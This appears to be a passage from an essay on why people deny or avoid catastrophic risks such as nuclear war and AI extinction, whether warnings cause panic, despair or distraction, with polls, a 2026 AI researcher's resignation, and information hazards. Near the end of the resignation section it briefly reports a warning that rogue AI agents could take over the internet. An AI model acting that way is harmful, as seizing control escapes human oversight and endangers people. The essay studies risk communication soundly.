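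Cohen uses "denial" more broadly than most people do. For instance, he counts a government's truthful statement that no massacre took place as a literal denial. In ordinary use, and in most writing about nuclear war, the word implies that the person ought to know that what they deny is true.

### When looking away is reasonable

Accusing someone of denying a danger assumes that they know about it, and many of the people campaigners have in mind don't. In April 2026 the psychologist Connie Peck wrote in *Why we avoid thinking about nuclear war*, published in Pearls and Irritations, that the public usually reacts to the nuclear threat with denial, avoidance and helplessness. But the first reason she gives is ignorance, which information could cure: many people don't realise the threat is as serious as it was at the height of the Cold War, because the media rarely mention it.

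Other people know the facts and think the risk is small. Yann LeCun may be wrong to dismiss the danger of extinction from AI, but calling his view denial assumes he is wrong, which is the point in dispute. How someone responds to new evidence is a better sign of denial. People in denial tend to drop one objection and pick up another, whereas someone who honestly disagrees can usually say what would change their mind.

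Some people accept that the danger is serious but decide not to dwell on it. Cohen thought this was unavoidable, because nobody can be constantly aware of how many children are starving. Liberties' *Against Nuclear Stoicism, or the Wisdom of Fear* criticizes most of the world for now treating nuclear destruction much like the chance of being hit by a car or bitten by a shark. The comparison with cars doesn't necessarily imply denial, because a driver who always wears a seat belt is acknowledging the risk even if they never think about crashes.

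Cohen also accepted that "there's nothing I can do" is sometimes true. He was harder on people who do nothing even though they know what they should do, have the means to do it and would run no risk. One citizen's influence on the risk of nuclear war is tiny but not zero. Gittings (2021), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, notes that leaders from Eisenhower to Gorbachev acknowledged that public opinion had affected their policies on nuclear weapons. Someone may feel helpless because they have never heard this, however much they know about the weapons.

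### Why people might look away

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 75 survivors of Hiroshima in 1962 for his book *Death in Life*. Many told him that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, although they could clearly see what was happening around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing and thought it had protected them from unbearable emotions. He later argued that people far from any explosion numb themselves to the prospect of nuclear war in a similar way.

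His interviews are strong evidence about the survivors but much weaker evidence about everyone else. The survivors had horrors to shut out, whereas most people have only read about nuclear war and may feel little because the danger is abstract. A fixed mental defence also cannot explain why concern changes so much over time. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982 to demand nuclear disarmament, although they had as much reason to go numb as people do today.

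The psychologist Paul Slovic used a similar name, psychophysical numbing, for something easier to test. He argued that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, and can even shrink as the number rises. In a 1997 experiment, he and his colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000, about eleven times as many. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 to help one hungry girl in Mali, but only $1.14 when the appeal consisted of statistics about millions of people. When the appeal combined the girl's story with the statistics, the average was $1.43.

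The charity result has not held up well. A 2016 meta-analysis found that describing a single victim had a very small average effect on giving, a correlation of about 0.05. Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated the 2007 study with about a thousand people, using hypothetical donations, and found no effect.

Extinction also differs from a distant famine because the victims would include the person answering the question. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested something close to Parfit's thought experiment, with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Fewer than a quarter of participants thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. After a prompt to consider the long-term consequences, about half did. Answers that shift this easily probably come from people who hadn't thought about the question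 before, so numbness isn't needed to explain them.

Economists have studied a more deliberate way of looking away. *Information Avoidance* (2017), a review by Russell Golman, David Hagmann and George Loewenstein, covers people who know information is available and would turn it down even if it were free. In one experiment, about 5% of students gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had the milder type of herpes virus, and about 16% did so for the more serious type. Fewer than one in ten people at risk of Huntington's disease, which is fatal and has no cure, take the genetic test for it. So most people want bad news about themselves if they can use it, but many avoid it when it is both dreadful and useless. Many people would put news about nuclear war in that category. Indifference can look like avoidance, however. In an experiment in China, many students who got free access to uncensored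 news didn't use it.

### The Shepherd and Kay experiments

In 2012 Shepherd and Kay, in *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance*, proposed that people avoid some public issues because they find them hard to understand. In their account, someone who is baffled by an issue feels helpless and dependent on the government. Distrusting an institution one depends on is uncomfortable, so the person comes to trust it more, and then avoids any news that might damage this trust. They tested the idea in five studies:

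| | Participants | What the researchers varied or measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 students in Canada | A simple or a technical description of two experimental energy sources | The technical version raised trust in government to manage them by 0.61 standard deviations |
| 2 | 46 students | The same for a biofuel | Trust rose by 0.61 and feelings of dependence by 0.68 |
| 3 | 163 Americans | How complex people found energy policy, and whether they read that US oil would last 40 or 240 years | People who found it complex wanted to know less about the shortage, but only in the 40-year version |
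| 4 | 197 Americans | A simple or a technical account of the economy | Among those hit hardest by the recession, the technical version raised avoidance of negative articles by 0.34 |
| 5 | 58 Canadians | The same | Trust rose by 0.75 and the wish to avoid economic news by 0.72 |

The results of Study 3 are the most disturbing, because confusion made people want to look away from a problem when it was close, but not when it was centuries away. If the same applies to nuclear war or AI, warnings that are both urgent and technical could drive away the people they are meant to alarm.

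None of these studies, however, was about a risk to humanity's survival, and in Study 4 people only rated how much they would like to read articles with certain titles. In the same study, the technical account made people who were less affected by the recession *more* interested in the negative articles. The samples were also small. An experiment with 48 people has only about an even chance of detecting a real effect of 0.61 standard deviations, so two such experiments should both succeed little more than a quarter of the time. Both did succeed, but by narrow margins, so the true effects are probably smaller than the published ones.

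Trust in government may also work differently for AI, where companies hold much of the power. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so feeling dependent on these leaders has evidently not made people trust them.

A simpler explanation is that people judge a danger by how others behave. Peck quotes the writer Jonathan Schell, who found it hard to believe that anything was wrong when nobody around him seemed worried. Bibb Latané and John Darley showed this effect in a 1968 experiment by letting smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two actors in the room ignored it, only one of the ten students tested did. The students could treat the actors' calm as evidence that the smoke was harmless, so they had no need to repress anything.

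### Belief and priority in the polls

The share of people who believe that AI or nuclear war could end humanity depends heavily on the question. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll about the size of the risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters on whether extinction was likely. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people chose up to three causes of human extinction that they thought most likely, and in 2026 YouGov asked about technology in general.

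| Poll | What Americans said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | See at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Think it likely that AI will cause human extinction | 27% |
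| YouGov, August 2025 | Pick nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction | 55% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Rank AI among their top two issues | 6% |
| Gallup, autumn 2026 | Name technology as the most important problem | 1% |
| Gallup, autumn 2026 | Name war, or fear of war, in general | 2% |

The 55% figure for nuclear war shows which cause of extinction people find most plausible, not how likely they think extinction is. Climate change came next with 34%. In a 2020 survey of millennials for the Red Cross, which CISAC's *Making the threat of nuclear war personal* discusses, corruption and unemployment led the list of important issues, and nuclear war ranked far lower. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) similarly found that people in 107 countries and areas put the economy, work, governance and safety first. Its table of important problems has no separate row for nuclear war.

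Jain's survey is the most useful because it measured belief and priority in the same people. It found that 25% of voters thought AI extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among the other voters, between 5% and 6% ranked AI that high. These numbers are rough because of rounding, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made hardly any difference to whether voters prioritized it.

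Widespread implicatory denial would look like this, but other explanations fit too. People may tick "likely" on a survey without believing it the way they believe their rent is due. Some answers may also express a political mood. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, though both groups lived through the same three years of AI news. Questions about concern are also ambiguous, as a commenter pointed out in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*. Some people will consider how likely extinction is, and others may answer according to how terrible it would be.

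Ranking questions have the opposite fault, because they hide every concern that isn't near the top. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' leading priorities in October. A family that can't pay its medical bills may reasonably put healthcare first and still care about AI. Some people who fear nuclear war might have named Iran, so a low figure for war in general may understate their concern.

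Voters also have little reason to rank an issue highly if they see no way to influence it. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that AI came well behind living costs in one survey, while 72% of people in another opposed an AI data centre in their community. A town can refuse a data centre, but people may oppose one because of noise or electricity prices rather than the risk of extinction.

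Many Americans accept that the danger calls for action. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A person who supports these measures but votes based on healthcare isn't denying the implications of the risk. The gap between belief and priority is therefore best read as an upper limit on implicatory denial, which could be far less common. Researchers could measure it better by offering worried people something easy and useful to do, such as writing to a legislator, and counting how many refused.

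Jain argues that voters will see AI as a theoretical danger until it affects their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where opinion turned against the Republicans much more sharply than earlier polls had suggested once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Voters could learn from that harm after it happened, which would not be possible with extinction.

### Do officials and experts deny too?

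Gittings argues that leaders are as prone to denial and false optimism as the public, and his best evidence is about pandemics. Britain's national risk register warned in 2013 that a pandemic could infect up to half the population and kill hundreds of thousands. In September 2019 a board set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a fast-spreading respiratory disease might kill 50 to 80 million people, and that the world was not ready. Gittings found almost no political or media discussion of the board's warning. Nobody had suppressed it, and the officials who failed to prepare couldn't claim they didn't know of the risk, since some of the warnings came from their own governments. This looks like implicatory denial, although ministers also had to weigh preparing for a possible pandemic against the immediate needs of hospitals and schools.

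It is harder to say whether nuclear planners are in denial. In 1982 Lifton and the legal scholar Richard Falk defined "nuclearism" as a psychological, political and military dependence on nuclear weapons, embraced as a solution to all kinds of problems. In *Why Don't We Take Nuclear Weapons Seriously?*, Rose McDermott, a political scientist at Brown University, similarly calls the belief that rational leaders keep the world stable "a salve", a way to avoid knowing how close extinction is.

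But many strategists believe in deterrence because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a comforting belief can still be correct. An expert who won't discuss the near-miss false alarms is more likely to be in denial than one who has studied them, weighed the risk and still trusts deterrence.

Gittings points out that officials with inside knowledge speak more freely once they have retired. Robert McNamara, defence secretary during the Cuban Missile Crisis, said forty years later that luck had helped to prevent a nuclear war. William Perry, who held the same post under President Clinton, now warns that nuclear policies threaten to end civilisation. These men may have been unable to face the danger while in office, or they may equally have understood it and kept quiet, which would be self-censorship. Their later statements fit both explanations, and only private papers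 from their time in office could show which is right.

The leaders of AI companies similarly warn of extinction while building more powerful systems. Some argue that less careful people would build the technology anyway, which is at least an argument about consequences. The OpenAI executives who reportedly put the release schedule ahead of two employees' warnings were closer to Cohen's implicatory denial, because they seem not to have disputed the warnings.

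### Does suppression cause denial?

Suppression could make denial more common. Secrecy makes a subject look like a matter for specialists, and if Shepherd and Kay are right, people who feel out of their depth will leave it to the government and stop asking. A lack of coverage also produces the calm that Schell described, and it deprives people of pictures that could make the danger feel real. Peck cites the psychiatrist Jerome Frank, who observed that distant missiles affect none of the senses, so thinking of them as real takes constant effort. The BBC kept such pictures off television when it shelved *The War Game*.

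Denial can also make suppression easier, because officials can easily keep a secret that nobody asks about. Cohen describes people who lived near the Nazi concentration camp at Mauthausen and told a historian forty years later that they had seen the smoke and heard rumours but had not really known what was happening. They had asked few questions, partly out of fear, since questions were dangerous in a dictatorship, but their silence helped to keep the camp's purpose unspoken. In a much milder case, Charles Graves tried to publish a history of the 1918 influenza pandemic on its fortieth anniversary and found publishers unwilling to risk alarming the public. His book came out about ten years later. By then, according to Gittings, mainstream opinion expected little trouble from infectious diseases.

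Censorship and denial can also exist without each other. Occupied Japan had strict censorship, but survivors were eager to write about the bomb. The United States had the reverse after January 1961, when a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina. The physicist Ralph Lapp soon revealed that all but one of the safety switches on one of the bombs had been in the firing position. Gittings, then a young campaigner, read this in the pacifist newspaper *Peace News* in February 1962 and often quoted it afterwards. In 1981 the Pentagon published its own list of 31 nuclear accidents, with some details removed. The facts were available to anyone who looked for them. But a pacifist newspaper mostly reaches people who are already worried, so we can't tell from this episode how a larger audience would have reacted.

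## The fear that the public will panic, despair or be distracted

Officials who withhold frightening facts from the public usually have a prediction about how people would react. In 1965 British civil servants worried that *The War Game* would cause "alarm and despondency". Those are two predictions, since alarmed people might act recklessly and despondent people might do nothing. A third has become common in arguments about AI, where critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harm the technology is already doing.

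| Fear | Testable claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Panic | People who hear the warning flee or turn on one another, in ways that worsen their own or others' chances | Injuries, violence or runs on scarce goods after a warning |
| Despair | Frightened people do less about the danger than people nobody warned | Less protective action in a warned group than in a comparison group |
| Distraction | Warnings about one danger reduce concern or action about another | Less concern about present harms after people hear about extinction |

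### Panic

By a strict definition, people panic only when they flee or fight in a way that worsens their own or others' chances of survival, for example by jamming an exit that was wide enough for everyone. Someone who runs out of a burning house is afraid but isn't panicking, because running is the right thing to do.

The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli began looking for panic in the early 1950s, as a student on a team that interviewed survivors of American disasters. The army paid for the work because it wanted to know how civilians would behave in an atomic attack. Quarantelli found very little panic. In *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), he concluded that people flee blindly when they think they might be trapped and feel helpless and alone. They have to see a way out that is closing, so miners sealed in by a rockfall, who have no way out, seldom panic.

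The sociologist Lee Clarke reported in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) that half a century of later research mostly supported this. When a fire at a Kentucky nightclub killed 165 people in 1977, most guests stayed with their companions and tried to help them. On 11 September 2001, about 99% of the people in the World Trade Center who were below the floors the aircraft hit got out alive, and survivors described strangers helping one another down the stairs.

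These studies rely heavily on survivors, who may not want to admit that they pushed someone aside. Some sociologists also define panic as irrational, which makes it rare by definition and excludes some of the best counterexamples. On 13 September 2007 the BBC correctly reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Savers queued outside the branches the next morning and withdrew about £1 billion that day, which made the bank's position much worse. The run stopped only after the government guaranteed deposits.

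The savers were acting rationally. Suppose 100 people have £1 each in a bank that holds £30 in cash and £70 in loans. If the bank has to sell the loans in a hurry, it gets half their value, so it has £65. The first 65 people in the queue get their money back and the other 35 get nothing. Anyone who expects the others to run should run too, even though everybody would be paid if nobody ran. Hoarding works the same way. In September 2021 news leaked that BP would have to limit fuel deliveries in Britain because it was short of lorry drivers, and motorists emptied thousands of petrol stations within days, although the refineries had plenty of fuel.

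A person who reads that AI might kill everyone within ten years has no escape route that is about to close and gains nothing by acting before others do. Quarantelli's account of panic and the logic of a bank run both suggest that such news should cause less panic than a fire. An imminent nuclear attack would be different, because people would compete for scarce shelter, petrol and road space. The nearest thing to a test came on 13 January 2018, when the state of Hawaii mistakenly sent a message to people's phones that a ballistic missile was approaching, and took 38 minutes to correct it. Most people looked for confirmation, rang their families or went indoors, though many had no idea where to shelter. Some drove recklessly, but there were no reports of deaths. Nobody knows how they would have behaved over several days of real attacks.

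Sociologists' findings from floods and earthquakes are a poorer guide to dangers that people can't see. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. That would have meant about 3,400 people, but some 144,000 left. They had heard contradictory statements from the plant's owner and from officials, but they drove away in good order and didn't panic. In the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987, scavengers opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine and contaminated 249 people. A crowd threw stones at the funeral of one victim, a six-year-old girl, because they were afraid her body would poison the ground. That comes close to the aggression in the strict definition of panic, so governments have reason to worry about such scenes.

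Officials can also do harm because they expect panic. *Elites and Panic* (2008), by Clarke and Caron Chess, distinguishes between officials who fear that the public will panic, officials who cause panic and officials who panic themselves. Kathleen Tierney, another disaster sociologist, used the term "elite panic" for the response to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005. Officials believed rumours, most of them false, of mass murder among the people sheltering in the Superdome. Two days after the storm, the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters, while people were still waiting on rooftops.

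Nobody has counted how often officials overreact like this and how often they stay calm, so elite panic could be common or rare. The term also makes it easy to dismiss anyone in authority who is worried. Jacob Mchangama, a campaigner for free speech, applied it to the World Economic Forum's 2024 survey of 1,500 experts, who ranked lies spread with AI among the gravest threats to humanity. The experts may have been wrong, but ranking threats in a survey is not a harmful overreaction.

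### Despair

In 1953, J. Robert Oppenheimer argued against the fear that citizens who knew the facts about nuclear weapons would despair. That year, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment that seemed to justify that fear. They gave high-school students a mild, moderate or very frightening lecture on tooth decay, the last with pictures of diseased mouths. A week later, the net share of students who had improved their dental habits was 36% after the mild lecture and 8% after the very frightening one. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified. People stopped paying attention, turned on the speaker, or forgot the message and played down the threat.

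Later researchers thought the result depended on whether people could see a way to protect themselves. The most widely used theory is the extended parallel process model. As *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* explains, it holds that frightened people either control the danger by taking precautions or control their fear by shutting out the message. If the theory is right, warnings cause despair mainly when they offer people no way to protect themselves.

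*Appealing to Fear* (2015), a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues, combined 248 samples from 127 papers, with about 27,000 people in total. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, which put the average recipient further in that direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people what they could do and 0.21 when it didn't. Tannenbaum's team also looked for circumstances in which fear backfired and found none.

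Individual studies sometimes find a backlash. In one described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Another problem is that researchers mostly measure what people say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study fear made no difference. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, some experts still argue that fear helps only in very rare cases.

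On this evidence, despair is not the usual response to a frightening message. But nearly all of the messages were about dangers that a person can avert alone, by brushing their teeth or getting an injection, and nobody can avert a nuclear war alone. The figure of 0.21 for messages without advice is probably a better guide to how people would respond to warnings about nuclear war. Even that may be too optimistic, since smokers know they can protect themselves by quitting even when a message doesn't say so.

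Climate change is a closer comparison. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One presented facts about the damage to provoke negative emotions. This intervention increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, more than any other. Belief in climate change rose most (by 2.3%) after people thought about it as something close to home, and support for climate policies rose most (by 2.6%) after they wrote a letter to someone in a future generation. None of the eleven increased effort on a tedious number-spotting task that paid for planting real trees, and several reduced it.

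Gloomy messages increased sharing, but nothing tested increased tree planting. Campaigners against nuclear weapons or unsafe AI mostly want people to talk about the subject and support policies, so the sharing result is encouraging for them. It is much weaker evidence of whether frightened people will put in any effort.

None of these studies settles how much unhappiness warnings cause. A person can lose sleep over a danger and still be more likely to write to their representative about it. The lost sleep is a harm, even if the fear that warnings lead to inaction turns out to be wrong.

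### Distraction

In June 2023, weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction, an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already causing harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

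*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) shows that the distraction argument has several steps that can each fail. In one version, talk of extinction increased hype and investment in AI, which then drew attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, proponents of the argument would still have to show that the money made people neglect other problems.

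Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people to test whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. The experiments had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about extinction, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about the benefits of AI. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

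In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and in the third they rated all of these. The extinction headlines did affect what people thought about extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's perceived capability to cause it by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of present harms was smaller and less consistent:

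| Rating of AI's present harms | Effect of extinction headlines when first measured | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If extinction stories distracted people from present harms, the figures in the table would be negative. Only one is, a drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in the second experiment. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the bigger third experiment. The only figure that remained significant after the correction was the first, +0.18. People in every group also thought that AI was more likely to cause present harms than extinction.

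Hoes and Gilardi's result is strong evidence against the idea that frightened readers forget about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because participants could rate as many dangers highly as they liked, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that effects on political agendas, research funding and regulation remain an open question. Reading five headlines in an online survey is also limited exposure compared with years of coverage.

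Some critics add that companies intend the distraction. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. This is a good answer to the accusation of bad faith, but it doesn't address the worry about crowding out, because sincere warnings take up just as much news coverage.

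### The Coxon resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. According to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his equity. He wrote that those developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed, replying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His colleague Samuel Marks added that it could happen in the next few years. Coxon's post received more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

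Insiders were telling the whole country that it might soon be dead, which is very like what people who fear panic have in mind. Despite Axios's headline, nobody in Congress panicked by the strict definition. Dozens of members called for action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into their systems, Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, which they introduced that month.

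Very little came of it in the short run. Solender reported that the House had four working days left before the November election, and that its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. According to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026), President Trump had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and raised a concern other than panic, despair or distraction, saying that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

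The News International credited the post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one piece of legislation. If it meant the bill that Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were preparing, it overstated the post's influence. Thune had said in July that he had been working on that bill "for quite a while", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report. But Reuters found that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff.

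In early October, Senators Warren and Blumenthal asked the administration whether lobbying had weakened its oversight of AI. According to Li Dan (2026), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the senators wrote that a May draft would have required companies to submit their most advanced models for a 60-day government evaluation, but that officials made the evaluation voluntary after executives objected.

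Public opinion shifted less than political opinion. In *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The margin of error was three points, so the change could easily be chance. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Neither poll included a question about extinction both before and after the resignation. But the idea was already familiar. In October 2025, 53% of respondents to a Yahoo/YouGov survey thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

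Coxon's resignation also competed with other AI news for public attention. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and warned that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. News about the Hugging Face break-in was still coming out. No poll could separate the effect of the resignation from the effects of this other news.

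Coverage of the following weeks describes no flight, hoarding or violence. SmarterArticles imagines a more typical reaction, in which someone reads the warning, mentions it to whoever is in the room and then asks a chatbot to draft an email. The lack of reported panic counts against the simplest version of the fear, that telling people they may all die is enough to cause panic. It is a weak test of other versions, because the warning gave people nothing to run from or to grab before others did.

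There are also few signs of despair, though no pollster asked people whether they had given up. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, and 55% thought slower development would be good, while 13% thought it would be bad. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop for now. People who had lost all hope would have little reason to care about the speed of development, but answering a poll takes so little effort that these answers are weak evidence of hope.

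Headlines about extinction do not seem to have distracted the public from other harms. After three weeks of them, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found concern about jobs. In New York, Coxon's warning may have helped draw attention to ordinary harms. He was due to testify to the City Council on 5 October, along with representatives of four big AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). One bill before the council would let people harmed by AI sue its developers, and another would give whistleblowers a share of the fines.

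### Senator Moreno's objection

On the day of the New York hearing, Senator Bernie Moreno sent Amodei the letter that complained of "panic-inducing" commentary. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, at a valuation Moreno put at close to $2 trillion. He couldn't understand how the company could ask Americans to invest their savings in a product while warning that it might lead to their extinction. Stan reports that Moreno quoted Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei himself, who had said he agreed with Coxon on most things and had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%.

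Moreno wanted Amodei to explain how the technology could improve people's lives, strengthen national security and defend against the threats Amodei was warning about. He did not ask him to deny the risks. Li adds that Moreno thinks the risks of advanced AI can be managed without a pause or giving up America's lead. Some commentators with no financial or electoral interest had a similar complaint about the tone. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) called anxiety about AI rational but the public conversation after Coxon's post absurd and irresponsible.

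The September polls provide little evidence for Moreno's claim about panic, but research on fear supports another part of his case. Warnings work better when they tell people what can be done, which a bare estimate of the chance that everyone will die does not do. However, Amodei had paired his warning with a proposal to slow down. Moreno wanted him to propose a different remedy, so much of their disagreement is about AI policy rather than how to talk to frightened people.

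Moreno's point about investors is a good one, but it isn't a reason to say less. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell buyers about serious risks. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic's filing contained some of the most extreme risk factors in the history of such documents. If Amodei believes what he says, leaving it out would have misled the investors Moreno wants to protect. Moreno could still ask why anyone who believes it would build the product, but Amodei couldn't answer that by keeping quiet about the danger.

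## When withholding information lowers the risk

A very small number of people might use some information to cause a catastrophe. This is a stronger reason to withhold information than the prediction that most people would respond to a warning with panic, despair or distraction. One person could be enough to cause the catastrophe, and nobody can take back a weapon design once it is public.

Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked other physicists to keep quiet about experiments suggesting that uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results anyway. Within days of the team's April paper, two German chemists wrote to their war ministry about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

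Szilard had more success the next year. He and Enrico Fermi found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish the measurement. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was not pure enough and concluded that it was unsuitable. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and vulnerable to Allied sabotage. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's mistake mattered, because some German officials suspected that purer graphite would work but thought it too expensive. Even so, an article by Fermi would probably have corrected the mistake at once.

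### Data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the risks of spreading information partly by the form the information takes. A *data hazard* comes from precise details, such as the plans for a hydrogen bomb or the genome of a deadly virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Merely showing that something is possible can also help a developer. After Hiroshima, any government considering an atomic bomb knew that one could be built.

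An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea or piece of data, even if it is already in print. Attackers have many possible methods to choose from and don't know which are worth the effort. Suppose only one of 20 methods would work and a group can investigate one a year. On average, the group would need ten and a half years to find the right one. A public warning that named this method could reduce the search to one year, even if it didn't explain how to carry the method out.

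Public warnings about a weapon can draw an enemy's attention to it, as seems to have happened with al-Qaeda. In a 1999 memo that a reporter later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept voicing concern about how easy such weapons were to make. As far as anyone knows, the programme that followed never produced a usable weapon.

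The more obscure a danger is, the riskier it can be to reveal even that it exists. Most people already know that hydrogen bombs are destructive, so a potential attacker would learn very little from a history of nuclear false alarms. A warning about a new kind of pathogen that only a few specialists have thought of could reveal much more.

Trying to hide information can create an attention hazard too. The lawsuit against *The Progressive* publicized the article it was meant to stop. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

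The philosopher Müller (2006) makes a more absolute argument for silence in *Some Information Is Too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*. He imagines that someone finds a way to kill all life on Earth at once. He argues that using the method would be wrong whatever the purpose, and that spreading it is also wrong if people have no other good reason to know it. Müller admits that he has no reply to someone who values freedom of information above everything the method would destroy. He also excludes political censorship from his argument. He thinks al-Qaeda should be free to defend its opinions on a website, but not to publish bomb-making instructions there.

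Müller's argument is convincing for a method that could only be used to kill everyone, but it applies to very few real cases. The genome of a pandemic virus helps people who design vaccines as well as people who want to start a pandemic. Whether to withhold information with both kinds of use depends on who could use it first and how much of it the defenders need.

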